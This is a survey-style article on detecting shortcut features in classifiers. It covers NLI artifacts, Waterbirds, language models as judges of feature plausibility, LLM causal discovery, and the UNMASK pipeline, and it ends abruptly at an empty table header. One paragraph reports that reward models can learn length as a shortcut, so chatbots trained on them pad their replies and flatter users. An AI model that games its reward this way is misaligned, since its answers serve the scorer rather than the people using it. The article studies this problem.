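# Using the causal common sense of language models to detect shortcut features in other models

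## Shortcut features and why data alone cannot identify them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species or emails into spam and not spam. Its makers collect examples labeled with the right answers instead of writing the sorting rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program, usually a neural network, until its answers match the labels. The procedure measures only this match, so the network may use any property of the input that happens to go with the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that a network trained on cows that mostly stand on grassland can score well by detecting grass, but then fails on a cow on a beach.

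Finding such shortcuts by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models for help. A large language model learns from its training text which things could plausibly cause or be relevant to others. With this *causal common sense*, it can usually recognise that grass does not make an animal a cow, which a set of labelled photographs may not show.

Researchers use several overlapping names for the problem, so this section defines the main terms. A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a word, a tone, a colour or a background. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that holds in a dataset but that nobody should expect to hold elsewhere. A model *relies on* a feature if changing the feature changes the model's output. A *shortcut feature* is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the label in its training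 data, but that is not part of the intended task. The *target model* is the model being examined.

### A text example and an image example

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For the best-known datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that these hypotheses contained clues to the correct label. Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict something, and words like *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* became strong signs of contradiction. For example, the contradiction for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier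 on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label for 67% of the test pairs in SNLI and about 53% in MultiNLI (MNLI). Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard example for images, which combines photographs of birds with scenes of water or land. The label is the type of bird. In training, about 95% of the birds of each type appear against the matching scene, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. Because mismatched combinations are rare, a standard network got 97.3% of the test pictures right on average despite getting only 60.0% right in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

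### Correlation, reliance and legitimacy

The statement that a model "uses a spurious feature" combines three claims: the feature correlates with the label in the data, the target model relies on it, and it has no legitimate part in the task. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the word *never* is associated with contradiction in MultiNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, which means that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word as for pairs without it. A significance test repeated on held-out data can rule out chance, but it cannot show whether the word is a shortcut. The paper formally defines a spurious correlation as any case where P(label | feature) differs from P(label), a condition that the shape of a bird meets just as well as the water behind it. To separate the two, its method instructs a language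 model to look for patterns that the task does not logically require. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This definition assumes the distinction between spurious and genuine features without explaining how to make it.

A correlation in the data also does not guarantee that a model relies on it. On MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that one of two standard text models ignored contradiction cues that the other used. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares weak and strong spurious correlations in the data for later stages of language-model training, and reports that performance often, but not always, fell under the stronger ones.

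One way to look for reliance on a feature is to compare existing examples that have it with examples that don't. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this for film reviews that mention music. It takes a model's accuracy on positive reviews that mention music, minus its accuracy on positive reviews that do not, and subtracts the same difference for negative reviews. A result near zero would mean that mentioning music makes little difference. The result was about 12 points, which means the model leans towards "positive" when a review mentions music. This is useful evidence, but reviews that mention music may differ from the rest in other ways, any of which could produce the gap.

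An intervention gets round this. A *counterfactual edit* is a rewrite of an input meant to change one feature and leave everything else as it was. For Waterbirds the edit is easy to picture: keep the bird and swap the scene behind it. Text is harder. If someone deletes the *not* from the sentence about the bamboo sticks, the sentence no longer contradicts its premise, so even a perfect model should change its answer. A usable edit has to drop the negation and keep the contradiction, as in "A woman is giving all of her sticks away". The experimenter then computes, for each pair of original and edited inputs,

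Δ = p(contradiction | edited input) − p(contradiction | original input),

where p is the probability that the target model gives to the label. If the average of Δ over many pairs is clearly below zero, the model was relying on the negation.

Even a perfect edit can't determine whether a feature the model relies on is a shortcut. If a waterbird's body is replaced with a sparrow's, a good model will change its answer, as it should. An intervention detects reliance on proper features and on shortcuts in the same way, so someone still has to know which features are proper.

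### Why the data cannot settle legitimacy

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs in which the type of bird always matches the background. A simple rule based only on the bird's shape fits this data, and so does one based only on the background. After deployment, the bird doesn't match the background in 200 of the next 1,000 photographs.

| Photograph | In training | At deployment | Shape rule answers | Background rule answers |
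|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 500 | 400 | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | 500 | 400 | landbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 100 | waterbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 100 | landbird | waterbird |

Both rules score 100% in training, and both would score 100% on any test set from the same source. At deployment the shape rule still scores 100%, but the background rule drops to 80% because it misclassifies all 200 mismatched photographs. These deployment scores assume that the customer wanted to classify birds. Exactly the same training set could have come from a customer who wanted to sort photographs by habitat, with the labels 0 and 1 standing for land and water. In that case the background rule would score 100% at deployment and the shape rule would score 80%.

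Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. Let S be the hypothesis that the labels mean the bird, and B the hypothesis that they mean the background. Then

P(S | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | S) / P(data | B)] × [P(S) / P(B)].

Both hypotheses predict every training label equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds stay the same however many photographs are added. People feel sure that the label means the bird because they have read the word "waterbird" and know what such classifiers are for, but the network receives the label only as a 0 or a 1.

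A network will still learn some rule, which may not be the one a person would choose. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where position also predicted the label. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have worked as rules. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label.

Perfect agreement also occurs in real data. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every sentence pair containing the words "nobody is" had the label contradiction. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, deliberately created the same situation by removing the 240 mismatched pictures from the Waterbirds training set. With those pictures included,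 standard training reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (their set-up differs from that of Sagawa and colleagues). Without them, it reached 33.4%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers and suggests that the network was mostly relying on the background.

So exceptions help, at least when the labels are clean: each waterbird on land is direct evidence that the label follows the bird. Once the labels are noisy, even plentiful exceptions can fail to decide the matter. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, construct a case with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y. Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ does in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different worlds produce exactly these figures:

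- X₁ causes the label, which copies it 75% of the time. X₂ is a by-product that copies the label 85% of the time on average (80% in one half of the data, 90% in the other).
- X₂ causes the label, which copies it 85% of the time. X₁ is a by-product that copies the label 75% of the time on average (80% in one half, 70% in the other).

Either way, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of cases, and the other three figures are also the same in both cases. Swapping the legitimate feature and the spurious one therefore leaves the pooled data unchanged. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data from a process of this kind, some other process yields the same data with a different set of stable features.

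They also tested it on handwritten digits, with the digit's shape as X₁, its colour as X₂, and the by-product's link to the label reversed at test time. A method that tries to infer the hidden halves from the data scored 67.2% when shape was the cause and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%. A third method, which received the true division into halves, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. This third result qualifies the argument, since data from several known sources can expose a feature whose link to the label varies between them. But the division is information beyond the inputs and labels, and it does not help with a correlation that is equally strong in every source.

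Accuracy on held-out data does not show which features a model relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in choices such as the random starting point. The models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under tests that probed what they had learned. Sometimes using the wrong feature even makes a model more accurate on the available data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor on that data should use them. That predictor would be useless to a clinic that wants a diagnosis before any doctor has marked the lesion.

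### "Spurious" is relative to a purpose

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine learning researchers seldom use that definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that framed the problem in causal terms. Far more called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was something a human would not use (53); some papers gave several reasons. These criteria can conflict. Bright nights coincide with large tides because the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a tide forecaster could still use it. Bell and Wang also point out that the background in the Waterbirds dataset is assumed to be irrelevant. A naturalist who knows where ducks live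 could reasonably use it as a clue.

Whether gender is a shortcut depends on the task. A program that predicts a person's profession from a biography should not use gender, however strongly the two correlate. In medicine, gender may be relevant. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2023) finds that its influence on disease detection varies by disease and is especially large for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), where a method that took gender into account improved a standard accuracy measure by 8.8%. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) notes that gender-neutral scores for the risk of reoffending can overestimate the risk for women, and that Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific scores for that reason. Even where gender is relevant, a database may record it in a misleading way. *Sex Trouble* (2022) warns that medical datasets often treat sex and gender as interchangeable, fixed and binary.

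A blanket list of forbidden features would therefore go wrong somewhere. The judgment has to take in the feature and the task together.

### Where language models come in

Researchers first got this knowledge from people. In a 2020 method described by Ye and colleagues, human annotators supplied information about variables missing from the dataset, so that training could use their common sense about causes. A language model is a cheaper source and can review thousands of features. Even a one-line instruction can supply the missing information. When Roder and Schweighofer instructed a general vision-language model to ignore the background, it reached 70.6% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds combination with no training on the dataset. It did much worse without the instruction.

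A language model can take two roles here. As a *proposer*, it reads examples or a task description and suggests candidate shortcut features. As a *judge*, it decides from a description whether a feature could legitimately matter to the task. This decision is a *plausibility judgment*. (Judges can also rate edits and answers.) A shortcut that the proposer misses is never tested, while a mistaken judge rejects a legitimate feature or accepts a shortcut. People can also do part of this work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT list the concepts in product and restaurant reviews, then decided for themselves which ones should not affect whether a review is positive. Whichever role the language model takes, researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the target model relies on a feature.

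The same questions arise for models that do not classify things. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's replies. People compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to score the preferred reply higher. The chatbot then trains on those scores. The preference serves as the label, so if the better replies also tended to be longer, the reward model can use length as a shortcut, and the chatbot will learn to pad its replies. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* suggests that such correlations probably contribute to wordiness and flattery in current systems. Length is a hard case for a judge, because some answers are long for the good reason that they cover more.

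Features also exist inside a network. A network produces long lists of numbers as it processes an input, and a single number rarely stands for one recognisable thing. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks these lists into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and learns to rebuild the original numbers from those few. A researcher can look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a short description, such as "female pronouns". A judge can then assess the description, and the researcher can switch the feature off to test whether the original network relies on it, without rewriting the input.

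## Judging a feature from its name or description

A judge can assess a feature without seeing any data, using only the feature's name, a short description and a sentence about the task. Suppose a table for predicting commute times has a column for favourite colour. A training procedure may use a chance correlation between colour and commute time, but a judge can reject the column from its heading alone. Much of what follows also applies to methods that give the judge descriptions of features inside a network, or ask it what makes a chatbot's answer good.

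*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early general version and is the source of the commuting example. A *prior* is what someone believes before looking at the data. LMPriors uses a language model to produce a prior from the variable names, then adds it to an ordinary learning procedure. The language model was GPT-3, which is now very old.

### From a prompt to a score

For breast cancer, the prompt describes the task and then gives four solved examples. "Lump size" gets a Y for important. "Patient name" gets an N, with the explanation that a name should not affect whether someone has cancer. The prompt ends with a new variable, and GPT-3 has to continue with Y or N. The method reads off the probability of each answer and computes

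score = log p(Y | prompt) − log p(N | prompt).

The variable stays in the dataset if its score exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0, it stays whenever Y is more likely than N. A variable with p(Y) = 0.2 and p(N) = 0.7 scores log(0.2/0.7) ≈ −1.25 and is removed, unless the user has set τ below that score to avoid losing useful features.

With this prompt, the judge has to say whether a feature is important for the prediction, and a shortcut feature often is. The surgeons' ink marks from the previous section do help to predict skin cancer, so a judge could approve them and still answer correctly. To catch shortcuts, the question has to be whether the feature could legitimately bear on the diagnosis.

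Choi and colleagues tested the method by merging the columns of two unrelated public datasets and checking whether GPT-3 could tell which columns belonged to the task. It separated them completely for housing prices mixed with wine quality, housing prices mixed with Adult Income (census data on earnings), and breast cancer mixed with housing prices. When they mixed breast cancer with Adult Income, GPT-3 scored a few census columns, such as gender and age, as important. Both are medically sensible choices, but the ages were those of the census respondents, not of the patients whose tumours the other columns described. A model given only the word "age" cannot detect that mismatch.

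They also trained simple classifiers before and after the selection:

| Main dataset | Source of the added columns | Accuracy before mixing | After mixing | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | Breast cancer | 80.7% | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| Adult Income | Breast cancer | 89.5% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Breast cancer | Wine | 96.7% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Breast cancer | Census employment data | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.4% |

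The test sets were small. For Adult Income, the whole loss and recovery came to five people out of 114. On breast cancer data mixed with wine data, Choi and colleagues compared GPT-3 with LassoNet, a neural network that selects features by how much they help its predictions. LassoNet kept a larger share of the wine columns than GPT-3 did.

This is easier than finding shortcuts. The wine columns were noise, and with enough data LassoNet should have learned to ignore them. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data, so more data of the same kind only makes it look better.

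The census experiment was closer to ordinary practice. From the names of 281 columns about Californians in 2018, GPT-3 picked 59 for predicting whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) was 74% accurate with all the columns and 83% accurate with the 59. Three other classifiers gained about one percentage point each. Two of those three could also use Lasso, a standard statistical method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful columns to zero, and it did exactly as well as GPT-3. A second statistical method, which looks for columns that are relevant but not redundant, did worse than GPT-3 with all four classifiers.

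A judgment about names can also shape what an agent learns to do. In a small simulated world called Island Navigation, a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, but its reward contains no penalty for getting wet. Choi and colleagues stated in the prompt that the robot is not waterproof, and had GPT-3 classify squares at different distances from the water as good, neutral or bad. The robot then trained on

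new reward = original reward + p(good) − p(bad).

The added term was −1 in the water, −0.3 close to it, 0.6 at a medium distance and 0.95 far away. Over ten training runs, the robot entered the water an average of 8,278 times without the added term and 2,917 times with it, and it learned the best route in both cases. People had supplied the crucial fact about waterproofing and the measure of distance, so GPT-3 only had to connect the two.

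### Feature selection since then

*LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) distinguishes text-based feature selection, which uses only names and descriptions, from selection that also uses the data. It notes that text-based selection depends strongly on the size of the language model. *LLM4FS* (2025) describes a variant in which the language model gives each feature a numerical importance score instead of a yes or no.

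*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It gave language models the column names and summary statistics such as averages, but no information about how any column related to the answer. The table gives average scores for three classification datasets, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and for three datasets with a numerical target, measured by R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain).

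| How the columns were chosen | Columns kept | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Statistics: most useful to decision trees | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| Statistics: relevant and not redundant | 33% | 0.872 | 0.663 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

Statistical selection clearly beat the small Qwen model when both kept a similar number of columns. The larger Llama model did much better than Qwen, though it also kept twice as many columns. Both language models are well behind current ones, so the comparison doesn't show how a frontier model would do.

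Memar and colleagues also tested how much the column names contribute. Qwen chose the same number of columns with real names, meaningless names, and real names attached to the wrong columns. On the numerical targets, the average R² was 0.556 with real names and 0.359 with meaningless ones. Most of the gain came from a Parkinson's disease dataset, where R² rose from 0.296 to 0.712. In classification, the names made little difference (0.775 against 0.759).

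On a dataset of house prices, the wrong column names reduced R² from 0.886 to 0.542. Qwen kept choosing many of the same names even though they now belonged to different columns, whose true summary statistics were shown beside them. A plausibility judgment therefore depends on an accurate label. This matters even more for features inside a network, because another model usually writes their descriptions.

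All of these studies score a selection by accuracy on data from the same source. That is the wrong measure for finding shortcuts, because a judge that correctly rejects the ink marks gets a lower score. The success of statistical selection is therefore weak evidence of which approach would be better at finding shortcuts.

### Judging cause and effect

Researchers have spent longer studying a related skill, deciding which of two things causes the other. The standard benchmark is the Tübingen collection of 108 cause-effect pairs from biology, climate science, economics and other fields. Inferring the direction from the numbers alone is hard. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applied a statistical test to 98 of the pairs. The test left the direction undecided for more than 60 of them and was right on about 70% of the rest.

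The names make the task much easier. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a data-driven method called RECI got 58.7% of the pairs right, while GPT-3, given only names and descriptions, got 83.5%. The best purely data-driven result they knew of was 83.3%. Combining names and data gave 84.5%, one more pair than GPT-3 got alone.

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) then popularised a simple multiple-choice version. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) describes the prompt as giving two variables with their descriptions and offering three answers: changing A changes B, changing B changes A, or neither causes the other. Mapping a whole system this way takes one question per pair, so 70 variables need 2,415 questions.

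Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, avoid that problem by asking for all the causal links at once. They used 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables each, on subjects from liver disease to football results. For each network, they pooled 18 answers from small versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and compared the result with the output of three statistical algorithms, each given 10,000 rows of data. The algorithms found 80% of the true links and the language models found 60%. But the language models got the direction right for 96% of the links they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. An equal mixture of the two was more accurate than either alone on 22 of the 26 networks.

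The errors are more worrying for shortcut detection than these totals suggest. Of the false links that the language models proposed, only 7% were true links reversed. Another 31% joined variables where one affects the other only indirectly, and 30% joined variables that share a common cause. Many spurious correlations arise from a common cause. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, which *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains by national wealth. A model that is excellent at judging the direction of causal links may still accept a link between variables that only share a common cause. Kitson and Constantinou used cheap models, and stronger ones may make this mistake less often.

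### Reasoning from stated facts

Two well-known benchmarks are designed so that world knowledge should not help. Corr2Cause, by Jin and colleagues, gives the model a list of which abstract variables correlate and which become independent once others are held fixed. The model must decide whether a causal claim, such as "A directly causes B", holds in every causal diagram that fits those facts. The results are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses.

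GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 85.5, but only 47.0 when the variables had new names. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini a prompt that laid out a standard algorithm for the task, and it scored 66 without any fine-tuning. It scored 84 when they split the algorithm's steps across four prompts.

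CLadder, also by Jin and colleagues, has about 10,000 yes-or-no problems about correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened otherwise. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every problem supplies the causal diagram and the numbers needed to solve it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the 2023 scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gets 94.7% on newly generated problems.

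Clarke and colleagues doubt that this shows causal reasoning, because CLadder itself contains shortcuts. Many problems about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. In one family of problems, the answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect". A random forest given only surface features like these, without the causal diagram, got 87% right. Removing the background and the diagram lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. The models still scored well above chance without any of the numbers.

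Causal common sense is a more innocent explanation for some of this. The problems in these experiments used everyday variables, so a model could often guess the missing diagram, or even the likely answer. Clarke and colleagues also report that every language model they tried without fine-tuning it on CLadder, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, scored between 48% and 53% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark. Those scores are hard to reconcile with real skill at causal inference. It is also odd that newer models did no better than older ones, while their random forest, trained on CLadder's surface features, scored 79%. CounterBench evidently has shortcuts of its own, and it may not be a clean test either.

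Language models have improved at practical causal tasks. On one leaderboard for *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning by agents that analyse data, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%. Judging whether a feature is a shortcut mostly requires knowledge of the world and seldom requires formal inference.

### The memorisation objection

The Tübingen pairs and the standard causal networks were on the internet long before most of these models were trained, so a high score may mean only that a model has seen the answers. Zečević and colleagues point out that a scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements on many mountains, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They call models that recite causal facts from their training text "causal parrots". *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*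 (2024) reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that many of them test only whether a model can recall such facts.

In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024), Feng, Qu and colleagues counted how often causal relations appear in the public training text of two language models, OLMo and BLOOM. The models were more accurate on relations that appear more often. The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on documents about invented variables. Reversed causal statements in the training text may also explain some errors on relations that the text often states correctly.

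Other researchers disguise the benchmark. Kitson and Constantinou renamed every variable, so that "asia" in a well-known network on lung disease became "endemic_travel". They had another model rate how recognisable each network still was, and found almost no relation between that rating and the benefit of adding the language models. However, Claude saw the true network when it wrote the new names and descriptions, which weakens the disguise. *DMCD* (2026) replaced names with X₁, X₂ and so on, reworded the descriptions, and also checked whether its language model could complete sentences from the benchmark papers. It found no sign that the model was recalling the published networks.

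Disguises of this kind keep the meaning, so they can show that a model did not look up the answer key, but they can't rule out that it is reciting a fact it learned, such as that travel to certain regions exposes people to tuberculosis. Hiding the meaning as well tests whether the model relies on such knowledge. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) asked Claude to rank genes as targets for cancer drugs using only the supplied measurements. Hiding the gene names changed 16% of the top-20 choices, so Claude had drawn on what it knew about the genes despite the instruction. The lists made with and without gene names contained the same number of approved drug targets.

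CLadder also has a set of problems whose causal links contradict common sense, and GPT-5.5 got 95.2% of them right, slightly more than on the ordinary ones. So it did not fall back on what is usually true when given explicit information, although CLadder's surface patterns could have helped here too. Smaller models are more easily misled. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, argue that just mentioning lung cancer biases a model towards answers that involve smoking. They replaced events with random letters before fine-tuning small models, which then did better on unfamiliar problems.

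The objection is much weaker for detecting shortcuts. The judge only has to recall that grass doesn't make an animal a cow and apply this to the right dataset, and training text covers ordinary tasks best. Memorisation still causes two problems. Scores on famous benchmarks probably overstate how well a judge will do on a specialised task, such as reading the logs of one company's machines. The judge may also repeat common falsehoods.

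### Combining a prior with data

The natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to let the data correct it. For two possible causal directions, the method of Choi and colleagues amounts to

log [P(A→B) / P(B→A)] = log [p_LM(A→B) / p_LM(B→A)] + log [p(data | A→B) / p(data | B→A)].

The first term on the right is the language model's prior, and the second is the evidence from the data. Two examples with invented numbers show how the two terms combine.

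Let A be altitude and B temperature. The language model gives "altitude affects temperature" a probability of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1 and a log-odds of 2.94. The measurements are noisy and slightly favour the wrong direction, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3 and a logarithm of −0.41. Adding the two logarithms gives 2.54, which is odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. The prior therefore leads to the right answer even though the data alone would have given the wrong one.

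Suppose A is the setting of a valve in a factory and B is the pressure in a pipe. Valves usually control pressure, so the language model gives 90% to A→B, a log-odds of 2.20. But in this factory an automatic controller opens the valve whenever the pressure rises, so the truth is B→A. The data favour the truth by 3 to 1, which adds −1.10. The sum is 1.10, or 75% for the wrong direction, whereas the data alone would have favoured the right one. A second, independent batch of equally strong data lowers the probability of the wrong direction to 50%, and a third lowers it to 25%. If the language model had started at 99%, it would have taken five batches to bring that probability below 50%. A description that mentioned the controller might have prevented the error.

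So the confidence of the prior matters as much as its direction, and few of these studies check whether judgments given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The sum also assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent. If the language model was trained on a paper about the same data, its prior already includes that evidence, and the formula counts it twice.

Kitson and Constantinou average the probabilities instead, so a wrong prior does less harm. In the factory example, one batch of data would leave the wrong direction at 57.5% instead of 75%. Averaging also weakens the result when the prior is right, giving 67.5% for altitude instead of 93%. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) trains a rule that decides for each pair of variables whether to trust the data or an expert, which can be a GPT model.

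None of this helps with a shortcut that matches the label perfectly, as in the bird photographs of the previous section. The data term is then 0 and the sum equals the prior. A judge that wrongly put 90% probability on the background would therefore stay at 90% until it got a mismatched photograph or a clearer description of the task.

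## Proposing and testing shortcuts in text classifiers

Text has no named columns for a judge to rate one by one, as a table does, so someone first has to decide which properties of a sentence to examine. Researchers used to do this by hand. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict that a hypothesis follows from its premise whenever it reuses the premise's words. In the training data, this rule gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. They built a test set called HANS, in which the rule fails for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a small language model that researchers often train further as a classifier, got 0% right on the pairs that only swapped subject and object.

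That took expert knowledge of one family of shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search with UNMASK. A proposer suggests patterns, statistical tests remove those that are not associated with a label, and edited inputs show whether a particular model relies on the remaining patterns.

### From examples to code

For MultiNLI, the proposer was GPT-4o. It received a description of the task and 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40. The prompt asked for up to five patterns per batch that recur in the text but are not essential to the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a description, a short justification and a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern looks like this, with the list shortened:

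`any(w in hypothesis.split() for w in ["never", "no", "not", ...])`

The code splits the hypothesis into words and returns true if any of them is on a list of 21 negation words. It takes little compute to run on a whole dataset and always gives the same answer for the same text. Language models are less dependable at checking for such patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava had Qwen3-32B, an open model, check for ten simple patterns, its answers matched those from code 93.9% of the time. For patterns that combined two conditions, they matched only 84.8% of the time.

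GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing near-duplicates left 395. The researchers then ran each pattern's line of code on the examples it came from and had Qwen3-32B compare the results with the pattern's description. GPT-4o rewrote the faulty code, and 301 patterns remained. A second round of merging, which also compared the examples that each pattern matched, left 172.

Some mismatches between descriptions and code got through. Ravuru and Srivastava describe one pattern as contradictory absolute terms in the premise and hypothesis, but its code returns true when exactly one of the two sentences contains *never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere*. Another pattern, from an experiment on film reviews, supposedly detects "favorite" in a negative context, but its code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" counts as a negation. A judge that read only these descriptions would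 assess the wrong features, much like the model in the previous section that saw the wrong column names.

### Filtering by association with the label

The next step is to find which patterns correlate with a label. The table uses invented numbers for 1,500 sentence pairs, a third of which are contradictions.

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a negation word | 160 | 140 | 300 |
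| Contains none | 340 | 860 | 1,200 |

With a negation word, the odds of contradiction are 160 to 140, or 1.14. Without one, they are 340 to 860, or 0.40. The odds ratio is

(160/140) / (340/860) ≈ 2.89,

and a value of 1 would mean no association. The real figure for this pattern was 2.86. (The paper's introduction gives that number for *never* alone, but its detailed results assign it to the whole list of 21 words.)

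A large odds ratio can be an accident, especially for a rare pattern. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. Suppose a pattern occurs in only six pairs and five of them are contradictions. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the chance that at least five out of six random pairs are is about

6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 13/729 ≈ 1.8%.

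This chance is the p-value. Researchers usually accept an association if its p-value is below 5%. But 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests, so about 26 could pass that threshold even if no association were real. UNMASK therefore controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted associations that are due to chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is below 0.05 × k/516, and accepts the associations with the k smallest p-values.

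UNMASK does this on 70% of the examples, then uses the other 30% to retest the patterns that pass. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The method also drops any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of a label's examples, assuming that it is probably part of the label's definition. It keeps the top ten of the remaining patterns, ranked by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples contain the pattern, and by how often the pattern predicts the label correctly.

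None of these filters involves a plausibility judgment, and the ranking favours whatever predicts the label best, as a legitimate feature often does.

### Testing whether a model relies on a pattern

A quick screening test uses existing pairs that contain the pattern but don't have the label it is thought to trigger, such as hypotheses with a *not* that don't contradict their premises. It measures how often the model wrongly gives that label, in this case "contradiction". The pattern passes if this rate is significantly higher than the rate for pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more training, so the screen filtered nothing out. Passing is also weak evidence of a shortcut, like any comparison of existing examples.

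The main test uses counterfactual edits, in which GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern but keep the label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The researchers then compute Δ, the change in the classifier's probability for the label, defined in the first section. They count a pattern as confirmed if the average Δ is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

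In one example, the premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The hypothesis denies this on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's edit, the temples "cannot" take that form "because this construction style is unknown". The code accepts the edit because "cannot" is not on the list of 21 words, even though it is a negation and the prompt had forbidden near-synonyms. Edits like this one probably make the test underestimate how much a model relies on negation in general.

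The procedure can also exaggerate the effect of a single pattern. When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, and the procedure attributes the whole shift to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the shift as an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes.

### Results on MultiNLI

The table describes each pattern by what its code does. The shift is BERT's average over three training runs, in percentage points.

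| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
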